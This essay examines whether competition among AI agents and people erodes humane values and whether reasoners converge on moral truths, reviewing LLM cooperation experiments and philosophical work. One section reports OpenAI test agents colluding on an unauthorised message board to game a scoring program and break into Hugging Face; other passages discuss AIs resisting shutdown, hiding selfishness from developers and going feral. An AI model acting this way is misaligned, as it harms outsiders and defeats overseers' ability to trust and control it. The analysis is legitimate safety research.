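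In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turn them into code. In simulated populations of 12, copies of high scorers replaced other agents until all 12 had the same attitude. If scores made no difference, an attitude that started with a third of the agents would take over in a third of the runs, but aggression took over in only 2% to 27%, depending on the model and prompt style.

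The result was different when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, averaging about 65%. Chance alone would give 67%, so selection had little effect either way. Cooperative strategies do well when they meet one another often and can tell deliberate defections from accidents. These conditions took away much of both advantages.

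### Selection on instructions to be selfish

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came closer to selecting on goals. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies, some putting the agent's own interests first and others the group's. They then simulated 512 users, each running one model with either a "selfish" or a "collective" instruction. Users tended to copy the model and instruction of those who scored better.

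The agents played three games in groups of 4 or 64. In the first, they paid into a common fund. In the second, they averted a disaster if enough of them contributed. In the third, they harvested a resource that grew back. They could see how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones. The table shows the share of users who had the collective instruction at the end, and the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

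| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that small groups help because some of them happen to contain only collective agents, who then do very well. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of 4 will be entirely collective by chance, but practically no groups of 64 will be. Group size also changed the return on contributing to the common fund, which doubles each unit and divides the result equally. For each unit, a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

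Selection raised cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games but mostly eliminated it in these larger groups. The theory of repeated games suggests this is because two players can each retaliate when the other defects, but agents in an anonymous crowd can't punish a free rider without also hurting everyone else.

Agents also struggled to share resources in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), an earlier study without selection. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and communication between the agents was key to success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which describes groups of five agents all running the same model, says the agents may simply have failed to foresee the effects of overuse. One version of the prompt therefore told them how much they could take before the stock began to shrink. Like the hint about mistakes that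 Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4, this adds a fact about the situation but no reason to care about the other agents.

A collective instruction changes what an agent aims for, but that isn't enough to make the new aim a final goal. A user can quickly replace the instruction with a selfish one, without changing the weights or any goals training put there. The models also interpreted the collective instruction differently. In the common-fund game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated in 68% of the situations Willis and colleagues tried, and Gemini's in 39%.

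### Cooperation learned from human writing

Language models are trained on a lot of text about fairness, promises and tit for tat before they play any of these games. Cooperation learned from this text may continue when the game doesn't reward it, whereas cooperation that the game itself produces should stop. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time in matches that were likely to end after one round, which is hard to explain by the payoffs. This cooperation seems to have come from training, and selection then eliminated the model. The older GPT-4o also cooperated about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' single games, and their simulated selection eliminated it too.

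Cooperating against one's own interest looks like better evidence of concern for others than cooperating for gain, but it can also be a mistake. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o worked out which action was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

A model's own habits can also look like the effect of selection. In the Claude runs of the donor game, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. Cooperation may therefore have grown partly because Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility and couldn't rule it out.

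Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how to separate the two effects. Their agents didn't interact. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly different prompts, did arithmetic for pay, and reworded copies of successful prompts replaced the prompts of agents that went bankrupt. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When it charged for the length of the answer instead, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The market put no price on accuracy in that case, but the agents had become terse, and Claude does arithmetic badly without writing out its working.

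In a third population, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This rise could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or an effect of Claude's rewording. Selection may therefore not explain the whole rise to 94%.

### An attack on an outsider

All of these games measure how agents treat other players. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills cooperated on a large scale to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not part of the test. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

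METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reported that much of the discussion was about tricking the program that scored the test, and that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how that program worked. At least one agent called the others' actions malicious and refused to take part.

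One incident is enough to show that AI agents can cooperate extensively with each other while harming outsiders, but not how often this would happen. The agents read each other's messages, so the 700 participants aren't independent cases. The incident also doesn't show that the agents cared about one another. Sharing what you have learned about a scoring program takes little effort and may bring useful replies, so agents that cared only about their own scores might have done the same.

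The investigation also does not establish whether training had encouraged the agents to work together. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but Redwood Research notes that this was outside the investigation's agreed scope. If using the boards led to higher scores, training may have reinforced the habit. Such reinforcement would have changed the models' weights, which none of the game experiments did, but it would still have rewarded the behaviour and not the motive behind it.

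### What an experiment on goals would need

None of these game experiments shows whether the pressure acts on final goals, the first of the four tests, because they select among fixed models, strategies or instructions. Other researchers have changed the weights. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2025 work that fine-tuned models to make more moral decisions. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned to compete for an audience's approval also did more harmful things. To study how goals are selected, researchers would have to combine such weight changes with inheritance.

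Researchers could start by fine-tuning copies of one model so that some value a partner's payoff and others don't, then check on unrelated tasks that the difference is real. The copies would play for points, and high scorers would pass on their weights with small variations. The researchers would also need a second population in which survival is random, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, to show how much the weights drift without selection. They could also vary how often agents meet their own kind and whether agents can see each other's preferences. If the theory is right, concern for others should die out in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when partners meet at random and preferences are hidden, and it should last longer when agents mostly meet their own kind.

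Selfish and caring agents can get the same scores in the game. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to take the survivors out of the game and give them choices where kindness no longer improves their score, such as a last round with an old partner or a chance to rob an outsider who can't retaliate.

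## Does competition among powerful agents preserve humane values?

The agents in these experiments compete for points, and a researcher can end the game at any time. AIs that controlled money, factories or weapons might compete far more fiercely, with nobody able to stop them. Many people fear that such competition would gradually eliminate every value that doesn't help an agent survive and spread. An agent that spends part of its income on music, or on looking after the sick, has less left for growth than a rival that spends nothing on them. After enough generations, nearly all the surviving agents might be descended from the rival.

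### Values that came from competition

Millidge, who had earlier argued that alignment generalises further than capabilities, addressed this fear in a keynote in December 2025. He pointed out that fierce competition produced humane values in the first place. People who work together can beat the same number of people acting alone, so our ancestors evolved drives that hold groups together. Affection leads friends to help each other through bad times, and anger leads people to punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it makes people resist anyone becoming strong enough to ignore the rest. Societies then built on these drives with ideas such as fairness, charity and duty, which each generation can teach the next.

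He also doubts that competition will leave only one ruthless type of agent. Plankton compete hard for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. When one kind becomes common, its rivals gain more from adaptations against it, so its advantage shrinks. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a world of identical agents, but it shows only that competition can preserve variety. The case that humane values will survive has to rest on cooperation.

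Millidge names six conditions under which competition produces cooperative values. One is that many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain a bully. To escape this restraint, an AI would have to become stronger than all the others together. If one AI has 40% of the world's power and three others have about 20% each, the three can still hold it back.

Agents also need something to gain from cooperating. People want many things at different times, so almost any two can find a trade that suits both. An AI that cared only about paperclips and another that cared only about staples would have less to offer each other, since each would want all the metal. A commenter on Millidge's talk suggested that they could merge their goals in proportion to their bargaining power. But the usual theory of cooperation assumes that agents stay separate, so it doesn't cover agents that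 merge.

Much of human morality exists to deter and punish cheats, so it depends on cheating being possible. AIs that could read each other's internal states might be unable to deceive one another. Millidge thinks such a world could be extremely cooperative, and perhaps good, but many human values would no longer serve a purpose in it.

Memory and reputation matter because an agent that expects to meet its partner again has a reason to treat it well, as with the farmers. AIs may have far better memories than people. But a reputation has to belong to someone, and if an AI splits into a thousand copies, it isn't obvious who inherits its reputation. Communication, another of the conditions, should also be easier for AIs, which could exchange internal representations instead of words. That would help AIs cooperate with each other but leave people out. Millidge suggests that people might keep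 up by connecting their brains to computers.

Finally, agents must be unable to calculate everything. Millidge regards a rule like "thou shalt not steal" as a summary of what usually happens to thieves. An agent that could work out in each case whether it would get away with stealing wouldn't need the rule. It might still cooperate nearly all the time, but only because it kept concluding that it wasn't yet time to defect.

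One commenter objected that it doesn't take superhuman calculation to drop a rule of thumb as soon as it stops being useful, since ordinary people do it. A child learns to ask its parents for lifts, then grows up and stops asking. But love for a friend can outlast the friend's usefulness, because evolution made it something we want for its own sake. On this view, agents that can reason about their own advantage develop a habit of cooperating when they compete, but they don't develop love. Evolution may have had to build love in because the animals it worked on couldn't do this reasoning.

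### Why the strong needn't bargain with the weak

People may not have equal power for long. Suppose two groups want a valley that yields 100 sacks of grain. They can agree on a split, or they can fight and the winner takes everything.

| | Chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Average result of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal groups | 50% | 10 sacks | 40 sacks |
| A much stronger group | 99% | 1 sack | 98 sacks |
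| A much weaker group | 1% | 10 sacks | −9 sacks |

Two equal groups both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40 sacks, so they have good reason to make a deal. A much stronger group will refuse any deal that gives it less than 98. The weaker group could hope for at most 2 sacks, and it may not get those, since it would rather give up the valley than fight.

The weaker group might offer to work instead. If its members need 10 sacks to live on and do work worth 12, the stronger group gains 2 by keeping them. But if machines can do the same work for 3 sacks, the stronger group gains 9 by using them instead. Economists rightly say that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but this assumes that neither can take the other's land and give it to a more productive worker.

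A stronger group that already cared about the weaker one would share the grain anyway, but these payoffs give an indifferent group no reason to start caring. Coalitions may not help people either, because if people have only 1% of the power, the three AIs that hold back the strongest can do so without them.

Several commenters on Millidge's talk made versions of this objection. One commenter could imagine an economy of machines with trust, reputation and something like affection, but saw no reason to be confident that these would extend to humans, or even to machines able to enjoy them. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, but the commenter thought a world of only companies would be dead. Another pointed out that human cooperation developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging.

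The drives might also take forms that nobody would recognise. Evolution could have found many ways to make a tool-using animal cooperate, and one commenter imagined social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. The equivalent of affection could be just a tendency to stay near whoever has brought rewards before. Millidge largely agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness, as it did in our case, but doesn't always. He still thinks cooperation may be a fairly large attractor, though it needn't include humans or lead to values we would call good.

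### Wild selection and domestication

In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks predicted that natural selection would produce selfish AIs, meaning AIs that behave in ways that spread their own designs at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Natural selection needs only three things: agents that differ, later agents that resemble earlier ones, and differences that affect how many copies an agent leaves. AIs meet all three conditions, since developers build many models, base new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly.

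In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AIs not to break the law and others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An AI with the looser rule has every option the stricter one has and some extra ones, so it will generally do better and more companies will adopt it. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. He thinks the usual sources of kindness in nature would not protect people, because reciprocity works only while people have something to offer, and favouring one's relatives would lead AIs to favour each other.

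The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, helps to show what his argument depends on. Let *z* be how selfish an agent is and *w* the number of copies it leaves. If copies are exact, the average of *z* changes in one generation by

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if more selfish agents tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Suppose half of all AIs are selfish (*z* = 1) and half are not (*z* = 0). If each selfish AI leaves three copies and each of the others leaves one, the covariance is 0.5 and *w̄* is 2, so the selfish share rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. If the selfish AIs leave one copy each and the others three, it falls to 25%. Both cases are natural selection by Hendrycks's three conditions.

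In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that whether selection favours selfishness depends on who or what does the selecting. Natural selection tends to favour it, but breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that AIs so far resemble dogs more than wolves, because people decide which systems to develop, copy and discard.

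Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domestication makes an animal or a machine safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for killing efficiently. They also accept part of Hendrycks's argument. If AIs began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, they would have gone feral, and we could expect them to be selfish and dangerous. Feral AIs might still escape blind selection if they were intelligent enough to plan their own evolution, but they would presumably plan it to suit their own goals, which need not be humane.

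It is harder to say whether commercial competition counts as domestication. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators insisted on them. Pan Am went bankrupt after the bombing of one of its aircraft over Lockerbie exposed failures in its security. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and ways to go wrong and its makers don't understand its inner workings. But they note that farmers bred useful crops for centuries without understanding genetics.

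The comparison with farmers is less reassuring than it looks, because developers who breed AIs for good behaviour may keep some that are only pretending. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeding sometimes turned potatoes poisonous, and they quote Darwin's remark that man can act "only on external and visible characters". They argue, however, that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair criticism of Hendrycks, whose argument is about what selection creates. But an AI could pick up a selfish goal in training, and selection on visible behaviour might then keep it.

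Customers also keep agents serving people only as long as the customers are people. In 2025, an audience member asked the philosopher Joe Carlsmith whether markets might reward goodness, since companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money. An AI seeking staples and another seeking paperclips could trade very efficiently without benefiting anyone else.

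### Races that everyone would like to stop

In a talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith asked whether good values would still lose if we solved the problem of giving AIs the values we intend. He expects AIs eventually to outdo people at nearly every job, but doesn't think that human values must therefore lose. Parents don't have to be good at fighting to protect their children, because they can hire a guard to work on behalf of what they value. AIs could work for human values in the same way.

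Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two ways in which competition could still lead to bad outcomes. One is a race that leaves all the competitors worse off. Two countries may each build a huge arsenal because the other is building one, though both would rather have small arsenals and spend the money on something else. Civilisations might similarly race to settle the universe and burn up much of it as fuel, though all of them would have preferred to go more slowly. These are versions of the farmers' dilemma. Agreements that each side can check and enforce would solve them, and everyone involved has a reason to want such agreements. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make them easier.

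The other danger is that good values are themselves a handicap. An agreement may not help, because a competitor that benefits from the handicap has no reason to give up its advantage.

### Stealing the winner's strategy

There is a simple argument that good values needn't be a handicap. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its name from the theory of games such as noughts and crosses. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, since an extra mark on the board never does any harm.

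Christiano applies this idea to influence over the future. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1%. People could form 99 coalitions, each with the same resources as the AI, and have each one copy whatever the AI does. Each coalition should then do as well as the AI on average, so people can expect to keep 99% of the influence. They could do better by working together against the AI.

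The argument assumes that people have AIs as capable as the rival, because otherwise they couldn't copy its strategy. It also assumes that any agent can use the same strategy, whatever its final goal. This is plausible for an agent that wants people to be happy and one that wants paperclips, since both can gather resources in the same way for a million years before one builds cities and the other builds paperclips. At most, the argument shows that agents with good values can expect to keep roughly the share they start with, not that they will win.

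The assumption fails if acting on good values slows growth. Suppose two populations start at equal size. One grows at 10% per period, and the other grows at 9.9% because it spends a little of its resources each period on what it values. After *t* periods, the second population's share of the total is 1/(1 + (1.1/1.099)^*t*).

| Periods | Population that only grows | Population that spends a little |
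|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1% |

A small handicap therefore takes a long time to matter. In the first 100 periods, the faster population grows nearly 14,000-fold, but its share rises by only about two percentage points. No population could keep growing at such rates for 5,000 periods, so resources might run out before the gap became large. But the same shift can happen in a world that is already full, if agents keep replacing one another and one kind leaves slightly more successors. Hendrycks points out that AI generations could be very short, in which case a thousand of them might not take long.

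The second population can remove the gap by delaying its spending. If it spends nothing for 1,000 periods, it grows at 10% like its rival and still has half of all resources. It also ends up about 2.5 times as large as it would have been if it had spent all along, so it can spend more in total. Because growth is so fast, spending all along would have added up to only about 1% of what it had left at the end. After waiting, it could spend the same amount using about 0.4% of its resources, and its share would fall only from 50% to 49.9%. A patient population that cared only about how much it spent in total would certainly wait.

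Humane values often can't be put off until the competition ends. Nobody can relieve a child's pain by paying for medicine a thousand years later. A population that wants to protect frail human bodies has to do so throughout the competition, while its rivals have no such weak point to defend. If it refuses to lie or to use methods that cause great suffering, it has to refuse during the competition, when lying and cruelty might be useful. Carlsmith adds that agents that stop to consider whether they are making a mistake may lose to agents that don't. And if the competition never ends, there may never be a safe time to start spending resources on humane values.

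### Agents that want only to grow

Carlsmith's most extreme case is an agent with "locust" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would get its owner to the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted paperclips would hate the waste, and could agree with a humane rival that neither would burn galaxies. Locusts would refuse to agree, because burning the galaxy is what they want. A humane agent can't copy them without destroying what it hoped to use later.

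Nick Land expected a similar kind of agent to win and welcomed the prospect, but Carlsmith mostly fears it. Carlsmith concedes that it's a little unfair to test a set of values against a rival picked to beat it, since almost any set of values will lose to some other set. Locusts are a danger only if something actually produces them. He thinks there may be some pressure toward them, because agents that start to want power for its own sake could gain an advantage over the rest.

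It is also unclear how much locusts could take. If a settled galaxy is easy to defend, humane agents could keep whatever they reached first. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defense is easy at about 80%, and so estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. No such war has ever been fought, so both figures rest on guesses about its physics.

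A locust world might not be completely empty of value. Locusts would need enough intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious, and they might be as varied as the animals in a forest. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously, but he sees less hope for kindness. Locusts might be nice to useful partners, but that wouldn't help the weak. He finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be terrible, and he thinks that is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

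### Could values stop being subject to competition?

Carlsmith's remedy is to keep locusts from being created or becoming powerful. A government, or a coalition of AIs, might ban the creation of such agents, or limit reproduction, weapons and settlement in space. It would need extraordinary foresight and control to succeed. It could also become a tyranny, or protect good values so rigidly that nobody could learn or discover anything. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of this control.

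Christiano's picture suggests a gentler way to separate values from competition. AIs would do the competing and gather influence that people could later use for any purpose. Meanwhile, people could take their time working out what they wanted. What they came to value wouldn't depend on what helps to win, as long as their AIs could protect them from rivals' attacks and propaganda.

But these AIs would have to build better AIs to keep up, and each new generation would have to keep serving the same people. Checking a successor's goals takes effort, and Carlsmith notes that agents can save that effort if they don't care what their successors want. If checking slows growth from 10% to 9.9%, the population that skips it again has 71% of the total after 1,000 periods, and the careful population has 29%. This time the careful population can't catch up by waiting, because a successor with the wrong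 goals has no reason to do the checks its makers skipped.

Even within a single power that has no rivals left, competition can start again. Millidge compares the danger to cancer, in which some of the body's own cells begin to multiply at its expense. Distance increases the danger, because a message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. Copies sent there would have to think for themselves and might drift away from the values they started with. Millidge suggests that an AI that couldn't trust its distant copies might decide not to send them, which would limit how far any one set of values can spread.

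If checking became easy and reliable enough, competition might stop influencing agents' values altogether. Powerful agents would then keep whatever values they held at the time, humane or not, so people who wanted humane values to last would have to make sure that those agents already had them.

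## Would capable reasoners reach the same moral beliefs?

Agents with no rivals left might still change their moral beliefs through reasoning. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, "it is wrong to torture animals for fun" might be true in the same way as "there is no largest prime number". Mathematicians who have never met can each prove the claim about primes, and a good enough reasoner who denied it would eventually find the mistake. If moral claims work the same way, good enough reasoners should end up with the same moral beliefs, and a superintelligent machine would discover the moral truth whatever its makers had taught it.

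A losing ticket helps to correct a false belief about floods, and a contradiction helps to correct a false belief about primes. Anyone who thinks they have found the largest prime can multiply all the primes up to it and add 1, and the result will have a larger prime factor. It is harder to say what would correct a false moral belief. Suppose the planter in the valley believes felling trees is wrong and the feller believes it is fine. They can agree on every forecast about the river, the price of saws and the mood of the townspeople, so nothing that happens in the valley will surprise one of them and not the other.

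Contradictions can expose some moral mistakes. A feller who thinks it wrong to destroy other people's property, but also thinks it acceptable to cut down the trees in their gardens, has to give up one of these beliefs. As with the job candidate's three contracts, the contradiction doesn't determine which one. Mathematicians can usually settle such cases because they start from the same axioms, but the planter and the feller may not share any.

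### Do moral facts explain anything we observe?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman set out this problem in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her thought includes the proton, because the proton made the trail. Suppose you turn a corner, see some youths setting fire to a cat, and immediately judge that it is wrong. To explain your judgement, we need the burning cat, your upbringing and your psychology. We don't seem to need to assume that the act really was wrong. If Harman is right, moral facts make no difference to what anyone observes, so no observation can count against a false moral belief.

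Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people use moral facts to explain events all the time. Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did, and what he did explains why we think he was depraved. Sturgeon asked whether we would have held the same belief if the moral fact had been different. If Hitler hadn't been depraved, he wouldn't have ordered those murders, and we wouldn't have thought him depraved. Similarly, burning the cat could hardly have been acceptable unless something else about the scene had been different. If the cat had already been dead, for example, you might have judged the act differently.

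This reply works for people whose moral views are already roughly right, and Sturgeon thought physicists rely on background theories in much the same way. But a Nazi could attribute the murders to Hitler's devotion to duty and would expect the same events, whereas physicists who disagree about protons expect different trails. So even if moral facts explain some of what we see, observation may not settle which moral theory is correct.

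### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution seems to explain many moral beliefs without appealing to moral truths. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) developed this idea into a well-known argument against realism. Her first premise is that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. An animal inclined to approach danger or attack its kin would leave few descendants. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees also protect their young and help those who have groomed them or shared food.

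Street thinks selection acted directly on urges simpler than moral judgements. These urges then influenced the judgements our ancestors made once they could talk and reflect. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that are not their own. She thinks our considered morality would have been quite different if we had evolved similar urges.

The realist now has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth. If there is no relation, selection has pushed our values about as wind and tide push a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda. The boat would arrive only by luck, and most of our moral beliefs are probably false. Street argues that the realist can't rely on reflection to correct them, because reflection always tests some of our values against others. If our values are all off course, so are the ones we use for checking.

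Suppose instead that there is a relation, because selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and argues that it has a better rival. On the rival account, the belief that we should return favours spread because people who held it returned favours, which brought them more help. The belief works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove. This explanation is equally good whether the belief is true or false, so assuming that the belief is true adds nothing to the explanation.

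Street concludes that moral truths depend on what we value. Her point about reflection matters even to someone with no interest in that conclusion. If every reasoner has to start from values it already holds, then more intelligence won't by itself lead reasoners with very different starting values to agree.

### How realists have replied

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are all flawed. Others try to do without it. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's kind of realism needs no tracking relation but faces another version of the dilemma.

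A third-factor explanation, like the one David Enoch has defended, also does not rely on tracking. It assumes that survival is usually good. Selection made us value survival because creatures that valued it left more descendants. Selection therefore happened to push us toward something good, so our belief that survival is good is true and we don't hold it by lucky accident, even though its truth never caused anything.

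Critics object that a third-factor explanation assumes a moral truth of the kind in dispute. Realists can answer that nobody can defend the reliability of eyesight without trusting some of what they have seen. But even if that answer is fair, an AI that wanted only paperclips could make a similar argument. It could assume that paperclips are good, note that training had made it value paperclips, and conclude that its belief was no accident either. A third-factor explanation may justify people in keeping their moral beliefs, but it gives a reasoner with different values no reason to adopt them.

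Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offered a more hopeful reply in 2012. They accept that evolution discredits many moral beliefs, including the belief that one has special reason to look after oneself, but they exempt universal benevolence, the principle that one person's good matters as much as anyone else's. An ancestor who cared as much about distant strangers as about his own children would have left fewer descendants, so selection can't easily explain why anyone believes the principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people reached it by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but it also lets us grasp things that were no use to our ancestors, such as higher mathematics.

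If they are right, any sufficiently good reasoner could discover a reason to care about everyone, including the weak. But a belief that evolution didn't favour can still be false. People may also have reached the belief that they should care about everyone by extending, for the sake of consistency, the sympathy that evolution gave them for family and friends. An agent that had never felt sympathy for anyone would have nothing to extend. The argument therefore works only if reasoners can discover universal benevolence without starting from sympathy, as they can discover theorems, and nobody has shown this.

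### What a debunking argument could do to an AI

Street's argument is an evolutionary debunking argument, which uses the evolutionary origin of a value to cast doubt on it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) points out that such an argument can matter for AI even if it is unsound, because an AI might accept it anyway. An AI that had learned from people to value human life might decide that people value it only because evolution made them. It might also doubt its values because people chose them for it, and people often influence others' values in ways that have nothing to do with truth.

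Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep such arguments from a capable AI. The premises are scattered through any large body of text, and an AI that noticed a gap might conclude that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good. Teaching it to accept only good arguments is also risky. An AI that had learned to reject bias towards humans over other species might go on to reject the importance of friends and family on similar grounds.

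They would therefore prefer an AI to change its values too little than too much. A wrong change could make a safe AI dangerous, but people can make a missed improvement later if they can still correct the AI. They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. As a trial, developers could fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The developers would then show the copies fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved, and have the copies vote on whether to kill a fictional person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, with one vote against being enough to prevent it.

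The hope that machines will find the moral truth depends on letting them follow moral arguments wherever they lead. Dale and Saad in effect advise against letting powerful AIs do this unsupervised, because nobody can yet predict whether such an AI would arrive at better or worse values.

### Have people's moral beliefs been converging?

Derek Parfit, who thought up the man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral theories, based on Kant's ethics, on agreements and on consequences, support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. He hoped that everyone would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, had thought hard about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought that deep disagreement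 under those conditions would be a serious reason to doubt that there are moral truths.

Because nobody can observe people under ideal conditions, Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, looks for evidence in history. He calls values liberal if they treat people as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual and oppose needless violence and coercion. He finds that societies have been moving toward these values for centuries. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half now are. Slavery, which Aristotle accepted, is now illegal everywhere.

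Huemer argues that the shift toward liberal values happened far too quickly for genetic change to explain it, and that chance wouldn't have moved so many countries in the same direction on so many issues. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually discovered this. The sciences developed in much the same way. Societies began with very different stories about how the Earth formed, and most of their experts now accept the same account.

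In Huemer's account, a few people in each generation see moral questions a little more clearly than the rest. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism, and once people had accepted that much, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Reformers tend to win because, on average, they are less biased and more influential than their opponents. If this is right, moral beliefs get corrective feedback from other people's arguments. Huemer claims that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and slavery is unjust, we should expect people to abolish it. He doesn't claim that the injustice of slavery physically caused anything.

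Something other than truth could produce the same drift. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the history fits better with the view that there are no independent moral facts. Michael Smith had also taken convergence as evidence for realism, and *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects that people can come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with good reasoning. *Moral Teleology* credits cultural evolution with modern moral progress and denies that realism can account for it.

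Self-interest could explain part of the drift, since people who live by trade gain from peace, and people who feel safe may find it easier to sympathise with others. Outside pressure could explain another part. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of the Mormon Church. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, which the church had endorsed until then. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

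Huemer argues against the idea that prosperity makes people liberal, because aristocrats were rich and secure but were usually the oppressors. *Testing Moral Progress*, which favours the explanation from wealth, points out that a society's wealth can have effects that an individual's wealth doesn't. For instance, rich societies have much lower birth rates than poor ones, even where rich and poor people within a society have about the same number of children. So the illiberal aristocrats don't refute the explanation from wealth. The same piece also questions whether moral opinions have converged or only changed, since they may vary as much now as they did thousands of years ago.

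These explanations predict different outcomes where liberal values bring no practical advantage. Forethought notes that if industrial economies have favoured such values, the trend may not continue once human labour has no economic value. Animals already provide a partial test, since they can't strike, protest or trade. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and people now kill about 200 million chickens a day. Huemer could reply that moral discovery is slow and unfinished, but the growth of factory farming is also what we would expect if much of the earlier progress depended on victims who could fight for themselves.

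### Reflection from different starting points

People may also agree today only because they haven't yet had to choose between their deeper values. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure diseases, since health serves either aim. Forethought expects them to disagree once technology lets them pursue exactly what they value. The first might want minds that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any desires, while the second might consider such minds nearly worthless.

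They have also done very little moral reflection so far, which the essay compares to walking a short distance from a shared starting point. Two people who set off in directions 10 degrees apart are less than 2 metres apart after walking 10 metres, but more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

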